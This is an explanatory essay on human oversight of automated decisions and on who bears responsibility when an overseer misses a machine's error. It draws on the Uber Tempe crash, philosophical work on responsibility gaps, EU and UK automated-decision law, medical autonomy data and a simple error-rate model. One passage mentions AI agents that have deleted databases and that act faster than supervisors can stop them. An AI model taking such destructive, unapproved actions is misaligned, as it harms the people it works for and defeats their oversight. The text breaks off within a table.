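# Human Oversight of Automated Decisions and Responsibility for Joint Errors

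## Joint errors and the conditions of moral responsibility

Human oversight of automated decisions means assigning a person, the overseer, to check, approve or stop a machine's decisions. Hospitals, welfare offices, police forces, carmakers and armies all use some form of it. The overseer is there to catch the machine's mistakes, but sometimes misses one and somebody gets hurt. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers disagree about who is then responsible: the overseer, the people who built the machine, the organisation that paired the overseer with the machine, several of these, or nobody.

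### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise it, sat in the driver's seat. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

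Uber's system handled all the driving on a fixed, pre-mapped route. The operator had to watch the road and the system, keep hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The car's data and footage from an inward-facing camera show the sequence of events almost to the tenth of a second.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
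| about 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classes her as a vehicle, not on the car's path | |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser ranging) detects an unknown, stationary object | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Class switches between vehicle and unknown object; predicted path switches between stationary and straight along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | Class changes to bicycle: first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | |
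| 1.5 | Class changes to unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Class changes to bicycle, fully on the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible; a one-second hold on braking begins | |
| about 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Hold ends; the software plans a gradual slowdown and sounds an alert | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

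The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software failed to predict her path. Each time her classification changed, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new, usually stationary, object. It could have used her measured speed to project a path across the road only if it had consistently classed her as a pedestrian, which it never did. It also did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. Uber's trainers did anticipate jaywalking, and they drilled operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that acted as jaywalkers.

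The late warning resulted from a design choice. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or for a very abrupt change in braking, and had programmed the car to wait one second before responding to one. The engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator got no alert during that second. Afterwards, the car would brake if it could still prevent a collision within those limits. If it could not, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the speed of impact. The first signal Vasquez received therefore came a fifth of a second before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 40 mph.

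While the car was moving on public roads that night, Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the console 34 percent of the time, and she did so 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Streaming records showed that a television programme was playing on her account for the whole trip. Allowing for the bend in the road before the crash site, the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. That was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

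Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that her lawyers later gave a different account. They said she was looking at a messaging app for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee, while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The difference affects how harshly one judges her, but on either account her eyes were off the road.

Uber had disabled or never installed several safeguards that might have saved Herzberg. The Volvo had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's setup switched both off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar shared frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. When Volvo simulated the crash with its systems on, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had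 an obvious interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But the British testing organisation Thatcham Research re-enacted the crash on a track and found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had Volvo's systems running alongside its own.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had also put a second operator in the car. It then removed that operator and gave the note-taking to the driver, who used a tablet on the dashboard. The NTSB considered this the loss of a safety layer. The inward-facing cameras could have shown who was using a phone, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's. Supervisors almost certainly knew that phone use was a problem, since Uber had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the preceding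 eleven months. The division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes an email that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, sent to executives and lawyers five days before the crash, urging them to put the second operator back.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of adequate measures against "automation complacency", the decline in attention among people who monitor machines that rarely fail. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

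The law treated the company and the operator very differently. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks on undisclosed terms, as Vanian reported in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (2018). The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before and passed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on the corporation's part but gave no reasons. She returned the case and asked for expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

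Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. A conviction could have meant eight years in prison, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber’s self-driving car* (2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, which covers recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday, the prosecutor told the judge at the hearing that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", and her lawyer replied that with a single person in the car a crash was "not a question of if but when".

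### Oversight arrangements and the errors they allow

Oversight arrangements differ most in what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, a machine's decision takes effect only after a person acts on it. For example, a program proposes a prescription, and the pharmacy dispenses nothing until a doctor signs. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervisor intervenes. The Tempe car worked this way. Vasquez did not intervene for most of the evening, and the car kept driving, as Uber intended.

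In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) draw much the same distinction and try to make it mathematically exact. They model the arrangement as a computation that can consult a human at certain points, and they call a consultation "real" only if the person's answer could change the output. (Stopping the process altogether does not count as a change.) This gives three grades of human involvement. In trivial monitoring, there are no real consultations, and the person can only halt the machine. In endpoint action, there is exactly one, and the person's answer is the output, as when route-planning software offers three routes and the driver picks one. In involved interaction, there can be any number, and the person and machine pass the work back and forth.

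The scheme is useful for exposing sham oversight, where someone signs off on results they cannot change. It fits Tempe less well. Chiodo and colleagues count interventions that the machine did not prompt, so a driver who can brake or steer at any moment seems to fall at the most involved end of their scale. By that measure, Vasquez had a great deal of influence over the car, but it prompted her to take over only once that night, for a few seconds, about nineteen minutes before the crash. They concede that what prompts an intervention matters when judging safety, even though it makes no difference to the computation.

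In a joint error, the machine is wrong, the overseer fails to correct it, and harm follows. In Tempe, the software mispredicted Herzberg's path, Vasquez did not brake or steer in time, and Herzberg died. An overseer in the loop contributes to the error by acting, for example by signing the wrong prescription. This may happen through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. An overseer on the loop contributes by failing to act. People tend to judge omissions more leniently than acts, but that leniency is hard to claim for someone whose whole job was to intervene.

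Overseers can also do harm by stepping in, as when they replace a correct machine decision with a wrong one. Uber's records contain a possible example of such a wrong override. In an earlier incident, an oncoming vehicle strayed into a test car's lane, and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. Whether this was a wrong override depends on what the software would have done otherwise, which the NTSB's description is too short to show. Often nobody can tell, because the override prevents the outcome that would have been the evidence. A joint error leaves a much clearer record, because the machine's bad decision is in the log and its result can be seen on the road.

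### Control, knowledge and four kinds of responsibility

"Vasquez was responsible for Herzberg's death" could mean several things, and people who argue about the case often mean different ones.

It could be a claim about causes, meaning only that someone's conduct was part of what brought the harm about. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates this sense with a scientist who is carrying a tube of poison when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks, and her colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but hardly anyone would condemn her for it. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, the chain of events would have been nearly the same, but she would also have been morally responsible. Vasquez's inattention was among the causes of Herzberg's death, since an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB deliberately limits its reports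 to establishing causes, and its rules keep it from assigning fault or blame.

Philosophers commonly hold that a person who causes a harm is morally responsible for it only if two further conditions are met. These conditions go back to Aristotle's remark in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that force and ignorance both excuse. The control condition requires that the person had suitable control over what happened, but philosophers have long disputed how much control is suitable. On one view, the person must have been able to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt attacked that view in 1969 with cases in which someone acts entirely on their own decision, but a hidden device would have forced the same act if they had wavered. Such a person could not have done otherwise and still seems responsible. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), proposed instead that control depends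 on whether the process that produced the behaviour was the person's own and was responsive to reasons, so that it would have gone differently if there had been good reason. Vasquez had the wheel and the brake within reach and a clear line of sight for more than five seconds, so if she lacked suitable control, it was because hours of uneventful monitoring had reduced her ability to pay attention.

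The epistemic condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what could follow. It includes "should have known" because ignorance is sometimes the person's own fault. A surgeon who never opened the patient's file is not excused by not knowing about an allergy recorded in it. Vasquez did not know that Herzberg was in the road, but she knew that Uber forbade phones and that her job was to watch the road, so the case against her rests on what she should have known.

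Someone who meets both conditions and has no further excuse is blameworthy for the harm. They deserve resentment, reproach and perhaps punishment, though it does not follow that anyone ought to inflict them. Blameworthiness comes in degrees, and several people can be blameworthy for the same death. Vasquez is blameworthy for Herzberg's death to the extent that she could control whether she kept her eyes on the road and knew, or should have known, what could happen if she did not.

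Answerability requires less. A person is answerable for a harm when others can legitimately demand that they explain and justify their part in it. A good explanation may be enough to settle the matter. For example, a train driver whose brakes failed owes the inquiry an explanation but may deserve no blame. Much of this answerability comes from roles. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes the duties that come with a position, such as a parent's or a teacher's, and notes that people who neglect the duties of their position are open to disapproval. Vasquez had accepted the job of watching, so Herzberg's family could fairly ask her where she was looking and why, whether or not they then blamed her.

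Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It can depend closely on blameworthiness, as it does for most serious crimes, which require a guilty state of mind. It can also arise without blameworthiness, as when a manufacturer has to pay for injuries from a defective product that it made with all due care. Vasquez became criminally liable when she pleaded guilty, and she was sentenced to probation.

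The four do not always coincide in practice. According to the NTSB's findings, Uber's decisions contributed to the death, but the company faced no criminal charge. Its settlement is also weak evidence of blame, because companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid a trial. A plea bargain does not measure how much blame a defendant deserves either, and Vasquez accepted hers while facing a possible prison sentence. It would be a mistake to infer moral blame, or its absence, from the legal outcome.

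### When the machine acts alone

The philosophical debate about machines and responsibility began with machines that operated without human supervision. Andreas Matthias framed it in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems that someone should bear moral responsibility, although nobody meets the conditions for it. This is a stronger claim than saying that the culprit is hard to find. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* contrasts such a gap with stepping in chewing gum, where the person who dropped it is to blame even though they are long gone.

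Matthias begins from the control condition, which holds that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can use that knowledge to choose among alternatives. People can meet this condition with ordinary machines because the manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave and tells the operator. If the machine behaves as specified, the operator is responsible for how they used it, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible for the defect. If neither had the relevant control, the event was an accident and nobody is at fault.

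Machines that learn disrupt this division because the rules they follow are no longer fixed when they leave the factory. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which its programmers cannot read as rules. A system that learns by trial and error in use has to make errors in use to improve. Programmers of such systems set up a learning process but cannot, even in principle, predict everything it will produce, and the operator knows even less. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible, and that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer or the operator responsible. He did not expect society to give up such machines, so it would have to live with this gap in responsibility.

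Matthias's argument depends mostly on the step from "could not predict this behaviour" to "had too little control to be responsible for it". The owner of a vicious dog cannot predict whom it will bite, or when, but we still blame the owner for taking a risk that was foreseeable in outline. For the argument to work, learning machines must be unpredictable in some deeper way than the dog is. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, which argues against a responsibility gap, adds that developers have a stronger duty to think about bad outcomes beforehand when they cannot foresee what a system will decide. The Tempe crash also fits Matthias's model poorly, although a self-driving car seems like the kind of machine he had in mind. People at Uber designed the system to discard an object's history whenever its label changed, to leave jaywalkers out, and to delay braking for one second,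 and they could have seen roughly where those decisions would lead.

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to warfare in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. The aircraft acted for reasons, of whatever kind such a machine has, and did not malfunction. If a human pilot had done the same, we would call it a war crime. Sparrow then considers each candidate for responsibility in turn.

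The programmers might be to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the military that the system could attack the wrong targets, responsibility for that risk falls on whoever chose to use it. And the more autonomous the system is, the less its choices can be attributed to its makers, much as parents stop being responsible for children who have grown up and left home. The commanding officer seems a more plausible candidate, since an officer who fires an inaccurate shell is responsible for where it lands, and one could treat the aircraft the same way. Sparrow replies that a shell does not choose its target. If the machine does, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible. That leaves the machine itself, but Sparrow thinks it makes sense to hold something responsible only if it could be punished,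 which requires that it be able to suffer.

Matthias thinks society will have to live with the gap, while Sparrow sees it as a reason not to use the weapon. He argues that fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for enemy deaths, as part of the respect owed to enemies even in war. An army violates this requirement when it sends out a machine for whose killings nobody can answer. The argument depends on how autonomous the weapon is. One that merely matches radar signatures against a list chooses its targets only in a limited sense, and its commander is much more like the officer with the shell. For the argument to work, the weapon must be independent enough that its commander is not responsible for its killings, but still unfit to bear responsibility itself. Sparrow thinks there is such a middle range, and compares the machines in it to child soldiers.

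In both arguments, the machine acts and it is unclear whom to hold responsible. In a joint error, a person had the power and the duty to intervene and did not. In Arizona, the police had Vasquez at the roadside within minutes, and she was the only person prosecutors charged. But the obvious candidate for blame may not meet the conditions for it. An overseer may have had a brake pedal but too little time to use it, or a duty to watch but a task that people are bad at. She may then be what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which she had little control. When there is an overseer, the first thing to establish is therefore whether that person had enough control, and knew or should have known enough, to deserve blame. If not, Matthias's and Sparrow's question about everyone else remains unanswered.

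## Why high-stakes decisions are seldom fully automated

How much blame an overseer deserves depends partly on why she was there. Uber needed an operator in Tempe because its software was still in development. Elsewhere the machine could often run alone, but a person stays because the law requires one, a lawyer wants one, or the people affected expect one. An employer that wants errors caught has to give the overseer time, information and authority, while satisfying a rule may require little more than giving her access to the system.

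### Legal limits in the EU and the UK

The best-known legal limit is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if the person affected never complains.

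Article 22 allows an organisation to automate a decision in three cases: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22 therefore doesn't require human involvement in every important decision. For example, a bank can let software refuse loans if its customers explicitly consent, and a human reviewer then sees only the refusals that someone challenges.

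Organizations can also try to get around the word "solely" by having a person press the button. The CJEU's case involved a similar arrangement. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and supplies them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

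The CJEU rejected that defence. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost all consumer loan applications with a low score. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself the automated decision. Otherwise people would lose their protection, because the bank generally could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would not have made a decision. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore prohibited unless an exception covered it, and the German court seriously doubted that German law supplied a valid one.

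Under the ruling, a score's influence on the decision matters more than who formally issues the refusal, but how much influence is enough remains open. A score that settles almost every application counts as an automated decision, but one that settles two thirds of them might not. The CJEU also accepted the German court's findings on the banks' reliance on the score and did not investigate it itself.

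The UK has since relaxed its rules. Its *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change, in effect since 5 February 2026, as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may now automate significant decisions in most cases if they inform the people affected, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions using sensitive data, which require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contractual need or legal authority.

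Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can specify by regulation which arrangements count as meaningful. The Act requires much less human involvement for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An intelligence official who could reject decisions but never did would be enough to meet this requirement, while a council official who did the same might not count as meaningfully involved.

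The EU may loosen its own rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would abandon the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. The presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, restored that structure in a compromise text, as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains, but still relaxed the contract exception. Under a May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU, an organisation could automate a contract decision as "necessary" even if a human could also have made it. A human could nearly always have made it, so under a strict reading of "necessary" the exception would almost never apply. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, as White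 reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but talks could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own.

### Rare cases, liability and licences

Data protection law can't be the whole explanation. The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, and American hospitals still put doctors in charge of machines. (The EU's AI Act adds separate oversight duties for high-risk systems.)

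Another reason is that automated systems are unreliable in unusual cases. A system that is right 99.9 percent of the time still makes a thousand mistakes in a million decisions, and they tend to cluster in situations its developers left out, as happened when Uber's self-driving software encountered pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Several people interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a study of AI agents in healthcare, had this worry even about paperwork. One warned that software writing patients' histories straight into permanent records would, over enough patients, make "terrible mistakes" that severely affected lives. Another said, "we don't like autonomy here." The interviews record fears in the field rather than error rates, and models have improved since, but hospitals and regulators act on those fears.

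Liability gives organisations a less admirable reason to keep a person involved. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a study of autonomous AI prescribing, draws on surveys to argue that such systems are unlikely to operate without at least nominal sign-off from a clinician. Under that arrangement, the AI acts and the clinician is liable if the patient is harmed. A hospital that fears a lawsuit has reason to want a careful check, but it also has reason to want just a signature, which costs less. Ben Green, cited by Chiodo and colleagues, argues that human oversight of government algorithms often fails to fix their flaws, while making them look legitimate and protecting vendors and agencies from accountability. Fear of liability may not always favour human judgment. If courts came to treat the AI's answer as the normal standard of care, a doctor who overrode it would take the legal risk.

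Licensing is a separate obstacle. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, checks whether a device is safe and effective but does not regulate the practice of medicine. States decide who may prescribe. Software could therefore meet the FDA's requirements and still not be allowed to prescribe. A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would let AI "qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs" if it had official authorisation. According to *The Clinician's Veto*, the bill is the first legislation to address autonomous AI prescribing, and the FDA had not cleared any such service by the time of the study.

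### The demand for a human who can give reasons

Many people would object to having a machine sentence them to prison or refuse them treatment, even if it were reliable, insured and licensed. Part of their objection is practical, because they want someone who can explain the decision and whom they can argue with. The GDPR partly meets this demand by giving people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

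In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that a person sentenced to life in prison or refused insurance coverage for a life-saving treatment deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake in that person's life, and not only an explanation. She calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision, and considers it a form of respect owed to human beings. On her view, something goes wrong when a machine decides, even if it decides correctly and human experts would all have agreed. She also argues that people who hand over such decisions lose something, because they stop exercising their own moral capacities. She concludes that there should be a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should deliberate on which.

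If the machine made fewer mistakes than doctors, leaving the decision to doctors out of respect for patients would mean that some patients die so that others can hear bad news from a person. A patient might reasonably prefer the better odds. Alternatively, the machine could make the decision and a doctor could explain it. Susienka would probably object that the doctor is then only a messenger, but many patients might accept that.

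Her argument also applies to only some of the decisions that people oversee. She limits it to relationships that carry special duties, such as those between doctor and patient or judge and defendant, and sets aside self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, so it gives no reason to employ a safety driver like Vasquez. It gives little support to perfunctory review either, since an official who signs without reading bears no more of the moral weight than the software does.

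### Counts of autonomy

Medicine offers the easiest check on the claim that full automation is rare. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classified every surgical robot that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. On scales of this kind, a level 1 robot assists a surgeon who stays in control throughout, a level 3 robot can plan and carry out a task once the surgeon approves, and a level 5 robot needs no surgeon. Of the 49 robots, 86 percent were at level 1, 6 percent were at level 3, and none were at level 4 or 5, according to a later review, *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*.

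By contrast, *Surgery 4.0* places laser eye surgery at level 4 already, because once the surgeon has set the parameters and positioned the eye, the lasers cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. It classes robots that mill bone for implants the same way, and describes machines that deliver planned doses of radiation to the brain as similar. The disagreement seems to be largely about what "autonomy" means. These machines operate without a hand guiding them, but a surgeon has chosen what to remove or irradiate, and who made that choice usually matters more for responsibility than who or what carried it out.

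*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 8,532 registered studies of systems, many of which may never reach patients. It put 184 of the studies, or 2.2 percent, at its highest level of autonomy, where software directly changes treatment settings, such as an infusion rate or ventilator setting, and no person has to authorise each adjustment. A stricter label in the same data yielded only six "semi-autonomous" trials, but the paper attributes that count to inconsistent wording and considers it less reliable. The figure of 184 may undercount automation in the ordinary sense, because software one level down can place orders or redirect patients without any structural requirement that a clinician be able to override it in each case.

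The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 devices on the FDA's list, none of them using generative AI as of September 2026. Most of what the newest models can do therefore cannot yet be used to automate a regulated medical decision. The total also does not show whether a clinician or the software makes the decision. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) points out that software for medical images might only move urgent scans to the top of a doctor's queue, or might interpret them without any clinician looking at them.

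Regulators have approved at least one medical product to reach its result without a specialist's review. As *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) recounts, the FDA gave this clearance in 2018 to IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. Patients with a positive result then see a specialist, who can discover a false alarm, but those with a negative result go home, so nobody can correct a missed case until the next screening.

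Public registers of government algorithms are less helpful. The US government's 2024 *Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* listed more than 1,700 uses when it came out that December. Agencies flagged 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety, but the flag doesn't show how much a system decides without a person. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is more informative on this point, because public bodies have to describe the human decisions and review around each tool. But they describe their own systems in free text, and a statement that an officer makes the final decision could mean an hour's reading or a single click. Neither register gives a ready-made rate of full automation.

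All these counts also depend on the unit chosen. A closed-loop pump that adjusts a dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, while a surgeon with a level 1 robot might perform three operations. Full automation is rare in medicine when counted by device but may be common when counted by decision, though each automated decision is usually smaller.

### Exceptions in late 2026

Robotaxis are the clearest exception on the road. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, carries passengers in several American cities with nobody behind the wheel. When a car meets a confusing scene, such as a blocked lane, it can request help from a remote worker. Waymo's blog post *Fleet response* (2024) says the software treats the worker's answers as extra information and stays in control of the car. Vasquez could have braked at any moment, whereas the remote worker mainly responds to requests from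 the car. That arrangement depends on the software detecting when it needs help, and in Tempe, Uber's software repeatedly reclassified Herzberg without alerting anyone.

It is hard to establish how much these cars depend on people, because companies publish little about it. Kyle Vogt, then head of Cruise, a rival that has since closed its robotaxi business, wrote in November 2023 that staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue more generally that "autonomous" is often a marketing term. It implies that a system is reliable enough to run without sustained human oversight, when hidden workers, such as data annotators, content moderators and junior operators, keep correcting it. That criticism of the word is fair, but a remote worker who helps a stopped car around a blocked lane isn't supervising it at other times,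 so hidden labour does not by itself make every crash a joint error.

Utah is introducing AI prescribing in stages. The state already allowed one company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that an AI from the company Nolla Health began issuing new prescriptions for acne on 5 October 2026. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that checks only a weekly sample.

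The physician becomes less able to prevent harm at each step. For the first 100 patients, she is a human in the loop and can stop a bad prescription before the patient uses it. Once she reviews prescriptions after they are issued, she can only limit the damage, perhaps by phoning a patient who has already started the cream. When she moves to weekly samples, most patients will have no individual overseer, and her main task is to notice whether the system as a whole is going wrong. If an unsampled prescription harmed a patient, no overseer would have missed the machine's error, because nobody would have reviewed that prescription, but someone would still have decided that a sample was enough.

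AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases. Medsker and Virmani describe agents working in live infrastructure, clinical workflows and legal processes, where they advise patients, draft legal documents and have deleted databases. Agents can act faster than a supervisor can stop them. A person may approve the task and the agent's permissions at the start, then see only the result, without reviewing the hundreds of actions in between. Such a decision counts as overseen if oversight is judged by the task, but not if it is judged by the action that did the damage. Some designs limit an agent's actions with rules set in advance.

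### Formal and effective involvement

The opposite problem arises when a person approves every decision but has no real influence on any of them. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) described a system at the American health insurer Cigna. Software flagged claims for tests and treatments that did not match its list of accepted diagnoses, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process sped up payment for routine procedures. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the denials were in practice automatic, even though doctors signed them.

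The Cigna doctors had formal involvement, since the procedure included them and a doctor who refused to sign could have turned a denial into a payment. They would probably satisfy Chiodo and colleagues' definition of a real consultation. Effective involvement also requires a reasonable chance that the person will notice and change a wrong output. This takes time and something to compare the output with. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* gives the example of software that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant, where the doctor can also look at the original image and form her own opinion. Even a conscientious loan officer can't check a credit score if the score is all he sees.

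Human involvement can also become less effective after a system is in place. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. It was meant only to inform decisions, but Susienka argues that in practice it has frequently become a stand-alone tool. This can happen without any change in procedure, if officials start agreeing with the program more often and reading less.

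Planting known errors is a better test of effective human involvement than measuring how often people disagree with the machine. The disagreement rate can mislead because an overseer who never overrides an excellent system may be doing her job perfectly. Airport security uses a similar test when software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener spots them. A hospital could add a few wrong recommendations to a doctor's queue, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients, and count how many she catches. If she catches almost none, the decisions are automatic in practice, even if the procedure requires human review.

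### From rare automation to joint errors

If people oversee most high-stakes decisions that machines help to make, it seems to follow that most of the resulting harms are joint errors. But the inference needs data about harms as well as decisions. Take some invented figures. A hospital makes 1,000 decisions with a machine's help, and people review 900 of them. The machine is wrong in 2 percent of the reviewed cases, which is 18, and the reviewers catch half, leaving nine joint errors. If the machine is also wrong in 2 percent of the 100 unreviewed cases, it adds two more harms, so nine out of eleven are joint errors and the inference holds. If it is wrong in 10 percent of the unreviewed cases, it adds ten, and joint errors become a minority even though people reviewed 90 percent of the decisions. Five wrong overrides would bring their share down to nine in 24. (The example assumes that every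 uncorrected mistake does harm.)

Which scenario is closer to the truth depends partly on what organisations choose to automate. If they pick the easy cases, as Utah did with acne creams, unreviewed decisions may go wrong less often than reviewed ones. But automation also increases the number of decisions, so a small error rate can cause a great deal of harm.

Incident databases can show that a type of failure happens, but not how often. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, relies largely on news reports. A case gets in only if someone noticed the harm, connected it with AI and published the story. A wrongly refused loan can easily go unnoticed because it looks like any other refusal. A well-documented entry may reveal who could have stopped a failure, but the database omits most errors that overseers corrected, so it can't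 be used to work out how often overseers succeed.

Mandatory reporting only partly helps in counting joint errors. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes. Its first summaries, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which a human driver must supervise, and 130 involving automated driving systems. These figures do not show what share of the crashes were joint errors. NHTSA cautioned that it had not adjusted them for the number of vehicles or the miles they drove, and that cars which transmit data automatically generate more reports. The automated group also includes test cars with a safety operator, like the one in Tempe. In addition, the machine may not have erred in a reported crash, since another driver may have run a red light.

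A proper test of how well people correct machines would record, for one kind of decision, how often the machine was wrong, how often the overseer corrected it, and how often the overseer wrongly overrode it. Organisations seldom publish such records, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

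## How human and machine errors combine

Whether a reviewer makes a machine's decisions better or worse depends on three rates: the machine's error rate, e; the share of its errors that the overseer catches, c; and the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overrides, w. The machine is wrong in a fraction e of cases, and she misses 1 − c of those. It is right in the other 1 − e, and she spoils w of them. Together this gives

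total error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Here e(1 − c) is the rate of joint errors and (1 − e)w is the rate of wrong overrides. An overseer "catches" an error only if she replaces it with the right decision. When the only options are to pay a claim or refuse it, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

### When review reduces errors

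Suppose a welfare office uses software to decide 10,000 benefit claims, and an officer reviews every decision. The figures are invented.

| e | c | w | Errors without review | Joint errors | Wrong overrides | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 75% | 2% | 400 | 100 | 192 | 292 |
| 4% | 40% | 2% | 400 | 240 | 192 | 432 |
| 1% | 75% | 2% | 100 | 25 | 198 | 223 |

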